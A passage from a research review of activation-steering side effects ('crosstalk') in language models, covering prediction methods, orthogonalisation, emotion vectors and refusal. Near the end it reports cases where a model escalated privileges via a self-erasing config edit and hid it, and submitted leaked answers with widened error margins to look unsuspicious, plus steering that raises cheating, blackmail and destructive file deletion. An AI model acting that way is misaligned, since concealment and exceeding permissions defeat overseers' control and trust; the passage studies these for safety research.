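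Cosine explained 6% of the variance on Gemma-3-4B, 1% on Gemma-3-12B and 19% on Qwen2.5-7B. Of the several variants tested, whitened cosine, which corrects for the tendency of all the steering vectors to point broadly the same way, worked best on the Gemma models. It explained 22% and 23% of the variance there, but did worse than ordinary cosine on Qwen. One would therefore have to measure the side effects first to know which variant to use.

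Even this modest success depends on the setup. When Ong and colleagues removed the main component that the whitened vectors share, cosine explained no more than about 3% of the variance. But removing the shared component from the ordinary Gemma-3-12B vectors raised the variance explained from 1% to 23%. In a smaller experiment on Gemma-3-4B, which steered each of 26 behaviours at its own layer, cosine did not predict crosstalk.

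The angle also depends on the layer. *ORBIT* (2026) found that the same pair of vectors can be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another. Choosing a different layer therefore changes the pattern of interference but doesn't remove it.

Vectors closer to the refusal direction did not tend to make the model refuse more, either. Ong and colleagues found correlations between cosine similarity and refusal of −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 on the three models, with 95% confidence intervals reaching no higher than 0.19. These results rule out the moderate positive correlation a safety check would need, so a low cosine with the refusal direction is not evidence that a vector is safe.

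*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, by contrast, found that overlap with the refusal direction correlates with fewer refusals. The results may differ partly because of the prompts, since Ong and colleagues scored how strictly models handled borderline requests and did not test attempts to bypass their safeguards.

### Why the effect can differ in each direction

The cosine between directions A and B is the same in either order, so it predicts the same effect for A on B's behaviour as for B on A's. But among pairs where both effects were significant, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26% of cases (39 pairs on Gemma-3-4B, 95 on Gemma-3-12B and 53 on Qwen). Thoroughness and disclosing uncertainty are one such pair.

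Few of these reversals look like noise. Ong and colleagues retested each pair with enough data, requiring both effects to be significant in their observed directions. All 39 pairs passed on Gemma-3-4B, 89 of 90 on Gemma-3-12B and 46 of 53 on Qwen.

Opposite signs are possible because the vector that produces a behaviour need not match the direction in which the rest of the model registers it. Call the second direction the behaviour's readout. Suppose that two steering vectors and the readouts for their behaviours are

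A = (1, 0), B = (0.6, 0.8)

a = (1, 0.2), b = (−0.5, 1)

The effect of a vector on a behaviour is its dot product with that behaviour's readout:

| Steering vector | Effect on A's behaviour | Effect on B's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.76 | 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.5 |

Vectors A and B each raise their own behaviour, and their cosine is 0.6, so the simple theory predicts that each will also raise the other's. B does raise A's behaviour, but A lowers B's. Any symmetric measure would get one of these signs wrong. The earlier example with happiness and compliance avoided this problem only because the compliance vector was also the readout for compliance.

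Symmetry is not the main reason cosine predicts crosstalk so badly. Ong and colleagues also split the matrix into a symmetric part and a remainder. When each vector's effect on its own behaviour is included, the symmetric part contains about 60 to 65% of the squared effects, so an ideal symmetric measure could explain far more than cosine does. Cosine also fails because it contains no information about the readouts.

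### Forecasting with a map and a probe

Ong and colleagues built a forecaster that estimates the readouts from ordinary, unsteered text. It works as follows:

1. Take the steering vector v at the layer where it will be added, such as layer 16 of 34 in Gemma-3-4B.
2. Run the unsteered model on ordinary prompts and record its activations at that layer and a few layers later (layer 20 in Gemma-3-4B). Fit a linear map, W, that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones. Multiplying v by W then estimates what the added vector will have become by the later layer.
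3. On the same text, train a probe, r, to predict the judge's score for the measured behaviour from the later activations.
4. Calculate the dot product ⟨Wv, r⟩. A positive result predicts that steering will raise the behaviour, and a negative one predicts that steering will lower it.

The same number can be written as ⟨v, Wᵀr⟩, where Wᵀr is the probe mapped back to the layer where steering happens. It corresponds to a or b in the example above. The predicted effect of steering one behaviour on another can differ from the predicted effect in reverse, because the vector and the probe come from separate procedures. The forecast also covers effects on behaviours that nobody has managed to steer, since these need only a probe.

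The map and the probes used between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers per model, less than 2% of the number of steered answers behind the full matrix. The table gives the average rank correlation between the predicted and measured side effects of a vector that the researchers had held out:

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
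| Probe without the map | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Map and probe | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the most similar vector's side effects | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Ceiling set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The copying method does best. It uses cosine to find the already measured vector closest in direction to the new one, then assumes the new vector will have the same side effects. Two vectors with similar directions do tend to have similar effects on a third behaviour, but it doesn't follow that one will produce the behaviour the other was built for. Copying is useful only to someone who has already measured the side effects of many vectors.

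### What the forecast gets wrong

The forecaster's results in the table cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes recognise well. On all 67 behaviours, its correlations fall to 0.22–0.30. The researchers also used the measured side effects of other vectors to tune how strongly the map is smoothed. With a fixed setting, the correlations on the two Gemma models were 0.27 and 0.33 instead of 0.35 and 0.39. Someone with no steering data should expect correlations closer to the lower figures.

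Ong and colleagues also checked how often the forecaster predicts the right sign. For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, it was right 68% of the time on Gemma-3-4B, 78% on Gemma-3-12B and 71% on Qwen. Always guessing the more common sign was right 50 to 58% of the time.

But cosine did nearly as well as the forecaster on the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, getting 66%, 75% and 67% of signs right. On matched pairs, the differences between the two methods were too small to distinguish from chance. The forecaster's advantage is therefore in ranking side effects and covering more behaviours, not in predicting the signs of the effects it predicts to be largest.

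The forecaster would also miss most large side effects. The 10% of effects it predicted to be largest included only 18 to 23% of those that turned out to be largest. A simpler method, which picks the behaviours that change most on average across all steering vectors, works better. Of its top five behaviours, 42 to 54% had large effects, compared with 25 to 34% of the forecaster's top five. For four core safety behaviours, the forecaster's rank correlation was only 0.18 on Gemma-3-4B and 0.23 on Qwen, and these figures are uncertain because there were only four behaviours to rank.

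The probes seem to be the weakest part of the forecast. When Ong and colleagues steered the model and used the real change in activations instead of Wv, the forecasts hardly improved except on Gemma-3-12B. When they also replaced the probes with readouts fitted to the measured side effects of other vectors, the correlations for held-out vectors rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. A simple dot product can therefore extract much of the information about side effects from the activations a few layers later. Probes trained on ordinary text tend to find the wrong direction, as Zou and colleagues' distinction between reading a concept and controlling it would suggest.

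### Does making the vectors perpendicular help?

If crosstalk depends on readouts, orthogonalising one steering vector against another may not reduce it. In the example above, subtracting the part of A that lies along B leaves A − 0.6B = (0.64, −0.48), which is perpendicular to B. But the effect on B's behaviour strengthens from −0.5 to −0.8, and the effect on A's own behaviour falls from 1 to about 0.54.

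It would be better to remove the part of A that lies along B's readout:

A′ = A − [(A · b) / (b · b)] b = (0.8, 0.4)

This vector has no effect on B's behaviour and keeps 0.88 of its effect on A's. The numbers are invented, but they show that orthogonalising can both weaken a vector and worsen its side effects.

In a 2025 study of personality vectors, Bhandari and colleagues found that making all five Big Five directions perpendicular weakened steering. They instead used selective orthogonalising, which separates only pairs with a cosine above 0.5, such as extraversion and openness. Their explanation is that some traits share meaning the model needs to respond coherently, so removing all of it pushes the vectors into directions the model doesn't normally use. They did not measure whether either approach reduced crosstalk.

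*Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) measured crosstalk with the original vectors and with five ways of reducing their overlap, from partly removing the largest overlaps to making every pair perpendicular. GPT-4o-mini scored answers to personality questions on all five traits, using a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B. Each figure is the difference in score between steering towards a trait and steering away from it, and the side effect is the largest change, up or down, in any other trait.

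| Steered trait | Own effect, original | Own effect, perpendicular | Largest side effect, original | Largest side effect, perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

After orthogonalising, every pair of vectors had a cosine of practically zero, but the largest side effect was still about as large as the intended effect. On average, the largest side effect fell from 3.1 to 2.9 points in Llama and from 2.6 to 2.2 in Ministral-8B, although the neuroticism vector barely worked in Ministral-8B with or without orthogonalising.

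The method finds the set of perpendicular vectors closest to the originals, and each new vector kept 83 to 94% of its original signal. Because the new vectors were so similar to the old ones, it isn't surprising that both the intended effects and the side effects survived. The similarity may also be why steering remained strong, unlike in the 2025 study.

Orthogonalising seemed to reduce fluency. For openness, fluency scores fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 out of 5 when steering towards the trait, and from 3.8 to about 2.8 when steering away. The original scores come from the 2025 study, so other differences between the experiments could explain some of the drop.

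Another method orthogonalises the vectors one after another, and its results depend on the order. With this method, steering Llama towards conscientiousness lowered conscientiousness by 3 points. The order probably didn't cause this, because subtracting overlaps can weaken a vector but can't reverse it. Standard software for this calculation sometimes returns vectors with their signs flipped, which could explain the result.

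The size of the side effects is also uncertain. Nearly all the scores are multiples of an eighth, a ninth or a tenth, and a standard questionnaire has 8, 9 or 10 questions about each steered trait. Each result therefore seems to rest on only 8 to 10 answers, all to questions about the trait being steered. Most vectors raised the other attractive traits and lowered neuroticism, or did the reverse. A judge could produce this pattern if it scores badly written answers as careless, unfriendly and anxious. Steering with random vectors that reduce fluency by the same amount would help to test this.

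Another experiment also shows that overlap between the two vectors doesn't fully explain the crosstalk. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) removed the second behaviour's direction from the steering vector at every layer, but steering could still produce that behaviour, at rates of up to 60, 70 and 80% in three test cases. These are the highest rates found, so typical effects may be smaller.

Subtracting an overlap can still prevent crosstalk if the measured behaviour depends on the part removed. For example, when researchers removed positive emotion from an approval-seeking vector, the vector stopped raising sycophancy. But crosstalk can also occur with almost no overlap, since role vectors nearly perpendicular to a sycophancy vector reduced sycophancy.

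### Removing the part that does the damage

An alternative is to use the side effect itself to learn which part of a vector to remove. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) does this for steering vectors that make models more vulnerable to harmful requests, learning a component of each vector that weakens safety and then subtracting it.

The components for corrigibility (accepting correction), self-awareness and power-seeking had cosines of 0.24 to 0.84 with one another across three models, so the damage seems to come partly from a shared direction. Removing an average direction from a sycophancy vector reduced the rise in successful attacks from 10.6 to 4.7 percentage points, while the vector still had its intended effect. The remaining rise could still matter in practice.

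This resembles removing the part of A along b in the example, but it protects only the behaviour the researcher had in mind. Removing a component learned from attacks on a model's safeguards won't necessarily stop the vector from making the model less accurate or colder.

### Training each vector to allow for the others

*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of steering several traits at once. Each steering vector is the weights of a probe that separates high from low examples of a trait. If the probes are trained separately, the first vector changes the activations in ways that were absent from the second probe's training data.

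Their solution, sequential adaptive steering, is to train the probes in order. They train the first on ordinary activations, and the second on a mix of ordinary activations and activations collected while adding the first probe's vector at random strengths. Because these random changes don't distinguish high from low examples of the second trait, the second probe learns to give them little weight. Later probes learn to discount all the earlier vectors in the same way. This greatly reduced the cosines between the vectors.

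They tested the method on Llama-3-8B by trying to raise extraversion and neuroticism while lowering agreeableness. GPT-4 scored the traits from 1 to 5:

| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Vectors trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Vectors trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

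Training in sequence moved all three traits much further and did less damage to the text. Scores on two broad tests of truthfulness and everyday reasoning stayed the same. Part of the gain may come from avoiding cancellation. In the 2025 study by Bhandari and colleagues, extraversion and neuroticism pointed partly in opposite directions, and adding two such vectors cancels some of each one's effect.

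Still, perplexity rose by 46%, just under the 50% that Hoppe and colleagues allow. They also note that the more traits they steer, the less strongly they can steer each one before the text becomes incoherent.

The experiment shows that the vectors combine better, but not that each affects only its own trait. The training makes each probe's measurement of its trait less sensitive to the earlier vectors. Adding a later vector may still change an earlier trait, because that depends on how the model itself reads the earlier trait. Steering with one vector at a time and scoring all five traits would test this directly.

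### Limiting collateral damage

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, take a more general approach. They don't choose a particular behaviour to protect. Instead, they look for the least disruptive way to move an activation a given distance towards the target direction. They define collateral damage as

D = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where h is the original activation and x is the steered one. The matrix Σ records how large ordinary activations tend to be in each direction and how they vary together, so changes along heavily used directions cost more. For example, if the average squared activation is 9 along one axis and 1 along another, a change of 0.1 costs 0.09 along the first and 0.01 along the second.

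The COAST method searches for the activation x with the smallest D among those that have the same length as h and a chosen cosine with the target direction. It slowed text generation by 0.9% to 4%.

They tested it by steering four models against refusal and measuring accuracy on six general benchmarks. For the same steering success, COAST was up to 20% more accurate than adding the vector in the usual way. But it barely differed from a simpler method, Slerp, which rotates the activation towards the target without using Σ:

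| Model | Steering success, Slerp | Steering success, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7 | 52.1 | 66.0 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7 | 54.8 | 60.1 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6 | 6.9 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3 | 19.5 | 71.9 | 72.2 |

Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping the activation's length constant, which both methods do, rather than from the measure of collateral damage.

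Nguyen and colleagues also report that the correlation between collateral damage and accuracy was stronger than −0.9 on every benchmark in Qwen2.5-14B. This supports the measure less than it seems to, because stronger steering both moves the activations further and lowers accuracy. Almost any measure of how far the activations moved would give a similar correlation.

The benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, so they don't show whether COAST reduces crosstalk with honesty or sycophancy. The method could also give little protection to behaviours that matter only occasionally. If Σ comes from general text in which the model rarely has to refuse, directions used for refusal will contribute little to it, and the method will do little to avoid disturbing them. Computing Σ from text that includes harmful requests, which the method allows, might help.

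### Steering only when needed

Applying a steering vector less often can also reduce the damage it does. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tried this with honesty and compassion in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, using system prompts that told models to be dishonest or dismissive. They trained a probe for each trait and steered only tokens whose activations fell on the wrong side of that probe's boundary.

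One version reflects those activations across the boundary:

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v

Here v is the trait direction with length 1, ρ is the activation's projection on it, and m is the boundary. With m = 0 and α = 1, projections of −2 and −0.1 become 2 and 0.1, while a projection of 1 doesn't change. A second version moves every projection below the boundary to the same target value.

On Llama-3.3-70B, both versions restored honesty and compassion about as well as adding a fixed vector to every token. Adding the fixed vector lowered scores on all three capability tests even at its best setting, and it made the model repeat itself most in long conversations. The reflecting version preserved capability best and made the model repeat itself least.

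The target version worked nearly as well, but Llama lost capability when steered towards honesty. The method relies on a probe to decide when to steer, and activations on neutral prompts, such as exam questions, fell below or close to the probe's honesty boundary. The method therefore kept correcting text that wasn't dishonest.

Steering fewer tokens doesn't change what the vector does to the tokens it still steers. If an honesty vector also makes answers colder, selective steering should do the same whenever it intervenes. Herbster and colleagues don't test this in their main results, although they have a judge for both honesty and compassion. Scoring compassion under honesty steering, and honesty under compassion steering, would be a small addition to their experiment.

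## What does crosstalk show about shared representations?

Crosstalk alone is weak evidence that a model represents two concepts together, because other mechanisms would change behaviour in the same way. None of the five main explanations fits every result. Researchers also disagree about whether emotion vectors represent emotions or the situations in which people tend to have them.

### Five explanations

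| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The two concepts share a direction | Vectors that overlap more cause more crosstalk, and removing the overlap stops it |
| Separate directions feed the same later computation | Perpendicular vectors can cause crosstalk, and blocking the shared components stops it |
| The vector came from mixed examples | Better-matched examples remove the crosstalk |
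| The vector shifts the whole character or situation the model is writing | Many behaviours change together, in combinations typical of people or stories |
| Anything disturbs the measured behaviour | Random vectors have much the same effect, and so does subtracting the vector instead of adding it |

The best evidence that crosstalk comes from a shared direction is the approval-seeking vector in Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, which stopped raising sycophancy once the experimenters removed its positive-emotion component. The Big Five vectors in Llama-3-8B fit this explanation worst, because their side effects stayed almost as large when every pair of vectors was perpendicular.

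Overlap between directions does seem to matter when steering emotion in a speaking voice. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) compares emotion directions built from half of ten speakers with directions built from the other half. The cosine between the two sadness directions was 0.58 higher than the cosine between sadness and the closest other emotion. The same gap was only 0.05 for anger and 0.01 for happiness, and the closest other emotion for both was surprise. The size of this gap separated the emotions that steering could produce from those it could not.

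The role vectors are the clearest sign that separate directions can feed into the same later computation. The sceptic, judge and devil's advocate vectors were nearly perpendicular to the sycophancy vector, yet they reduced sycophancy about as much as it did.

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) show that refusal vectors with different directions can act through mostly the same connections in a model. They built the vectors by three methods, and the cosines between them ranged from 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, they scored the connections between later components by how much of the steering effect they carried, then looked for the smallest set that recovered 85% of the effect. In Gemma 2 2B, about 900 of 8,790 connections were enough for the difference-of-means vector. The sets for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90%, and a set found with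 one vector also worked for the others. Random sets twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

All three vectors were meant to control refusal, so this doesn't show that happiness and refusal vectors use the same connections. Running the same analysis on a happiness vector that weakens refusals would test that directly.

Pandey's experiment on Gemma-2-2B fits this explanation worst. The model used many of the same attention heads to judge statements and to respond to a mistaken user, but silencing those heads changed its sycophancy and not its judgments. Apparently, two behaviours can share components without both depending on them.

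Training can also change how later layers use a direction. Anthropic found that emotion vectors were about equally active in Claude Mythos Preview before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. But the effects of steering with individual sparse autoencoder features often changed during post-training. Crosstalk measured in one version of a model may therefore differ in the next.

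Mixed examples are the best explanation for why Gao and colleagues' moral-norm vectors pushed the model towards a particular answer letter. They also contributed to the problem in the speech model, where about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from using the same speakers. Collecting more examples of the same kind is unlikely to help, because a vector can be stable and still contain something other than the intended concept. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), vectors from 100 pairs of examples usually had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with vectors from 500.

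The positive-emotion vectors are the hardest case for this explanation, because they raised sycophancy even though the emotional and neutral stories covered the same topics. *Behavioral Couplings* reports another counterexample, in which steering a fine-tuned model towards one behaviour also produced a second. When the experimenters used the same responses to extract the vector again from Qwen3.5-9B without that fine-tuning, the second behaviour stayed at 0% at every layer and steering strength. The responses alone therefore can't have caused the crosstalk, although the original model may have been unlikely to show the second behaviour under any steering.

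### How a change of character would spread

Bigelow and colleagues' account of steering, in which a vector changes how probable a concept is, suggests how one vector could change many behaviours. If the concept is a character, the probability of any behaviour y in response to a prompt x is

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | c) P(c | x)

where the sum runs over the characters c that the model might be writing. Suppose a cheerful, eager-to-please character agrees with false claims 80% of the time and every other character does so 20% of the time. If steering towards happiness raises the probability of the cheerful character from 10% to 60%, agreement rises from 26% to 56%. The happiness vector needn't contain anything about agreement. Bigelow and colleagues tested their model on answers that matched the steered persona, however, so their success in predicting those answers is not evidence about crosstalk.

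The harmful-code vectors fit this account best. A vector fitted to one piece of harmful code made a model give domineering answers to unrelated questions, much as if it were writing a villain. The peacekeeper vector fits worst. A peacekeeper ought to agree with people more readily, but steering Gemma 2 27B towards that role hardly changed its sycophancy.

The idea that any intervention disturbs the measured behaviour fits the moral dilemma results in the Dark Triad study, where nearly every intervention, even subtracting the antisocial features, raised the share of harmful choices. It can't explain the results for pain, because the pain vector made the model choose to delete a user's photos far more often than random vectors did.

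Ong and colleagues' results suggest that the size of a side effect depends mostly on how fragile the affected behaviour is, but whether that behaviour rises or falls depends on the combination of steered and affected behaviours. They also tried to predict side effects from how similar the two behaviours' written definitions are. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.07 to 0.10 with the measured effects, so similar definitions are a poor guide to which behaviours will interfere with each other.

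### Are emotion vectors really about situations?

Peiris proposes a version of the character-or-situation explanation. Sofroniew and colleagues extracted their vectors from stories about 171 named emotions. This method finds whatever in the model's activations varies with those names, even if the model's representations are organised around something else. Peiris suggests that these representations are organised around features of a situation, such as how constrained the model is, how many actions are open to it, whether the consequences are reversible and whether anyone is monitoring it. People use emotional language to describe such situations, so the emotion vectors pick up part of this structure.

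Steering with emotion vectors could work even if the vectors miss part of how the model represents a situation. Suppose a model represents a situation with three numbers: how few options remain, how clear the path to act is, and how closely someone is watching. If desperate characters differ from others mainly in the first number and relaxed characters mainly in the second, the desperate vector will be roughly (1, 0, 0) and the relaxed vector roughly (0, 1, 0). Adding either vector changes the situation the model represents, so steering works. But a model hiding something from a watchful user might be at (0, 0, 3), which has zero projection on both vectors.

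This could explain why desperation raised cheating in Claude Sonnet 4.5 while positive emotion raised destructive actions in Mythos Preview. If emotions drive behaviour, it is hard to see why an unpleasant emotion would be dangerous in one case and pleasant ones in the other. On Peiris's account, the model continues the text in whatever way suits the situation. In human writing, someone with few options left often resorts to extreme measures. For a model stuck on an impossible coding task, that means cheating. Someone with the right tools and a clear path tends to act decisively, and writers usually describe that state in positive terms. For a coding agent, acting decisively can mean deleting files without asking.

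The account also explains why steering Mythos Preview with a vector for either paranoia or perfectionism made it stop to think more often and act destructively less often. Paranoia is an unpleasant, agitated state, while perfectionism is a personality trait that can go with almost any mood. Peiris suggests that both put the model in a situation that calls for care.

Peiris also draws on Anthropic's tests of which tasks its models prefer. Preference correlated with high-arousal emotion vectors (0.35 to 0.43), but not reliably with pleasant ones (−0.14 to 0.22). Anthropic concluded that the vectors reflected engagement more than positive feeling.

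The argument is weaker where Peiris discusses cheating by Sonnet 4.5. Peiris first reports, correctly, that steering the model towards desperation made it cheat more without making its text sound desperate, but later cites the same experiment as one in which steering changed the tone and not the behaviour. The second description is wrong, so the experiment doesn't show that steering an emotion leaves behaviour unchanged.

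### The best case for functional emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues found internal representations that make a model behave as a person would under an emotion. They call these representations functional emotions, and they don't claim that the model feels anything.

Their best reply to Peiris is that emotions are partly judgments about situations. Goldenberg and Gross describe appraisal theory, in which an emotion depends on how someone judges an event, for example whether it is new, relevant to their goals or under their control. On this view, desperation consists largely of representing oneself as having a vital goal and no way to reach it. Evidence that the "desperate" vector tracks dwindling options would then support the emotional reading as much as the situational one.

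Appraisal also answers one of Peiris's main objections. Peiris finds it odd that Mythos Preview's hopeful and satisfied vectors rose when it presented a false proof, because the model had achieved nothing. But emotions depend on what someone believes about a situation, whether or not the belief is true, so people are often pleased with wrong answers.

Unpleasant emotions can be functional without all having the same effect. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but fear makes people retreat and anger makes them confrontational. A paranoid person and a perfectionist may both check their work twice, for different reasons. Peiris objects, fairly, that an account with a separate effect for every emotion is hard to prove wrong. But the situational account has the same weakness if someone chooses the relevant situation after seeing the result.

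Goldenberg and Gross aren't persuaded that Claude has functional emotions. They argue that an emotion must also reorganise processing, as when fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions, and that the vectors in Sonnet 4.5 only change what the model writes. The later results from Mythos Preview partly meet this requirement, because steering changed how often the model stopped to think before acting. It is still unclear whether emotion steering changes what a model attends to. Refusal steering mostly doesn't work that way. When Cheng and colleagues froze every attention score, the numbers that decide how much each token draws on earlier ones, steering lost only about 9% of its effect. Repeating the experiment with a fear vector would help answer the question for emotions, although attention in a language model is only loosely analogous to attention in people.

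### A test on concealed wrongdoing

Peiris proposes a test that uses transcripts Anthropic already has. In two rare cases, earlier versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then hid it.

In the first case, the model needed to edit files but lacked permission. It found a way to insert into a configuration file code that would run with privileges it wasn't supposed to have, and it designed the code to disable itself afterwards. In the second, the model had instructions not to read database records that contained the answer to its task, but a search that was accidentally too broad returned the answer. The model submitted the leaked number and widened its stated margin of error so the result wouldn't look suspicious.

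Anthropic analysed both cases with sparse autoencoder features and an activation verbaliser, a tool that describes activations in words. While the model was building its workaround in the first case, the tool's descriptions were full of excitement. When the model hid the evidence, the descriptions shifted to avoiding detection, and features for concealment and strategic manipulation activated. The system card reports no emotion-vector readings for either case, though Peiris notes that Anthropic may have taken some.

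Applying the emotion vectors to these transcripts would test whether the vectors represent functional emotions that drive such behaviour. If they do, some recognisable emotional pattern should persist through the cover-up. If they only capture the part of a situation that people describe emotionally, they should activate during the exciting phase and stop during the cover-up, while the concealment features stay active.

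A flat reading on a model's emotion vectors during deliberate deception would matter in practice, because it would mean that monitoring those vectors can miss such deception. It would be weaker evidence about what the vectors represent, since a person can hide something calmly and two transcripts are a very small sample. It also wouldn't show that desperation is just a by-product when a model cheats on an impossible task.

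For those cases, Peiris suggests checking whether features for cheating become active before, during or after the rise in desperation. If they become active before or during the rise, Peiris would treat desperation as a correlate of the situation and not the cause of the cheating. Timing alone can't show whether desperation is a cause, because desperation and the cheating features could rise together and both contribute to the cheating.

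A more direct test would separate emotion from situation in the stories. Writers could produce stories about both calm and desperate characters, with no options left and with many. An experimenter could then build one vector from the difference in emotion and another from the difference in options, and compare how much each raises cheating. However, a character who is desperate despite having many options is unusual, so stories about one may be odd in other ways.

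### How much emotion is in the words alone?

Part of the evidence for emotion vectors is that they identify what a character feels in stories that never name the emotion. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested whether doing this requires a language model.

Barenholtz used three older sets of word vectors. Each word has a fixed list of 300 numbers that reflects the words it tends to appear near, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit". Averaging the vectors of all the words in a story gives one vector for the story, which is the same whatever order the words are in.

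The original stories were unavailable, so Barenholtz used 709 stories covering 12 emotions that a Qwen model had written from the same instructions. These forbid naming the emotion or using a direct synonym. Barenholtz built a difference-of-means direction for each emotion, as in the original study, and tested the directions on new topics:

| Measure | Directions built from stories | Directions built from the emotion's name | Chance |
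|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking a story with the emotion above one without it | 84–88% | 75–80% | 50% |
| Picking the right emotion out of 12 | 41–51% | 28–33% | 8% |

The ranges cover the three sets of word vectors. Even the vector for the word "desperate" has some success at identifying desperate stories that don't contain the word, because those stories still use related vocabulary. Barenholtz cites a story about desperation from the original study, in which a man faces arrest, has no job and has lost his wife. The example also fits Peiris's argument, because the same words reveal the man's emotion and describe his lack of options.

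The result was similar for text that people wrote without such a ban. On Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions, the ranking score was 79 to 82%, and it fell by only about one percentage point when Barenholtz removed every comment containing an emotion word or a synonym.

Language models do outperform word vectors in some tests. Barenholtz repeated part of *The Pain Axis* and found that word vectors ranked pain sentences above control sentences 85 to 88% of the time, compared with 91 to 100% for language models. Word vectors were much worse at telling pain from intense positive experiences (66 to 71%), which every language model in the original study could do.

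These findings weaken claims based on decoding, or reading a concept from activations. If averaged word vectors can sort stories by emotion, a language model's ability to do so doesn't show that it has a concept of emotion beyond the associations between words. Better evidence would come from passages that use nearly the same words but differ in one emotionally important fact. Sofroniew and colleagues included some tests of this kind, and averaged word vectors can't reproduce their results.

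Claims based on steering are less affected. If adding a vector raises a model's rate of blackmail, the vector has changed the model's behaviour, whereas an average of word vectors produces no behaviour to compare. Barenholtz accepts that this comparison can't test the steering results. But a steering vector's name usually comes from the examples used to build it and from what it can decode. A "desperate" vector can therefore raise cheating even if "desperate" describes it poorly. The vector might partly represent the vocabulary of people in trouble, and make the model continue the way a text with that vocabulary would.

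### Does the model use the direction when nobody is steering it?

A steering vector can change behaviour without being part of how the model normally produces that behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes finding a way to control a concept from finding the internal variable the model uses for it. A steering vector may combine several concepts, and other vectors may work equally well.

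Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured the gap on two word tasks. A Qwen model put verbs into the past tense, and a Llama model translated English into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten examples, which were paired correctly in one version (such as "dog" with "perro") and shuffled in the other. The researchers tried to restore the right answer on the shuffled prompt by changing the activations at its last token.

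As a reference, they replaced those activations with the ones from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later one. This produced the right answer on all 64 prompts. They scored the other interventions by

E = (average gain from the intervention) / (average gain from the reference)

where the gain is the rise in the log-probability of the right answer relative to an alternative.

| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
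|---|---|---|
| Replace the activation with the one from the correct prompt | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Add the steering vector, scaled to the natural difference between the prompts | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Add the steering vector at its effective strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |

The effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural difference, so steering at that layer did not recreate the state the model reaches when it performs the task normally. In Qwen, three other directions worked at least as well as the intended vector when scaled to the same length: the natural difference for each prompt, the average natural difference from other prompts, and another task's steering vector. A random vector did much worse. In Llama, only the intended vector worked.

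Shih and colleagues chose settings where steering was especially effective, and tested only one layer in each model. Emotion and honesty vectors may behave differently. Still, the result shows why it matters how large a steering vector is compared with the activation changes in ordinary text. Experimenters rarely report this comparison. If a happiness vector weakens refusals only when it is many times longer than the difference in activations between a cheerful and a neutral conversation, the crosstalk may never occur without steering.

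They also give an example of an edit that the model does use as it would its own state. They trained a model to follow a series of moves and write down its position after each one. When they changed the internal record of part of that position without changing the written text, the model worked out its next position from the altered record in 80% and 91% of cases in two versions of the task. Edits of the same kind in random directions had this effect in about 2% of cases. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match. Researchers could test emotion steering in a similar way. If a vector makes the model represent itself as having few options, the vector's effect should depend on which options the task offers. The model should cheat more when a loophole is the only option, and take an honest solution when there is one.

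Swapping natural activations between transcripts would test more directly whether the model uses a direction when it isn't being steered. Anthropic has pairs of similar, unsteered transcripts in which Mythos Preview either paused to think or acted destructively, and positive-emotion vectors were more active before the destructive actions. An experimenter could swap only the part of the activation along the positive-emotion direction between the two transcripts. If destructive actions became more common when that part was larger and less common when it was smaller, the model would be using the direction at its natural strength. In a similar experiment on sycophancy, the part along the steering direction accounted for only 30% of the difference between two runs.

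Another option is to delete the direction. If cheerful conversations make an unsteered model more sycophantic, removing the positive-emotion direction should reduce that effect. A null result would be hard to interpret, because other components may compensate.

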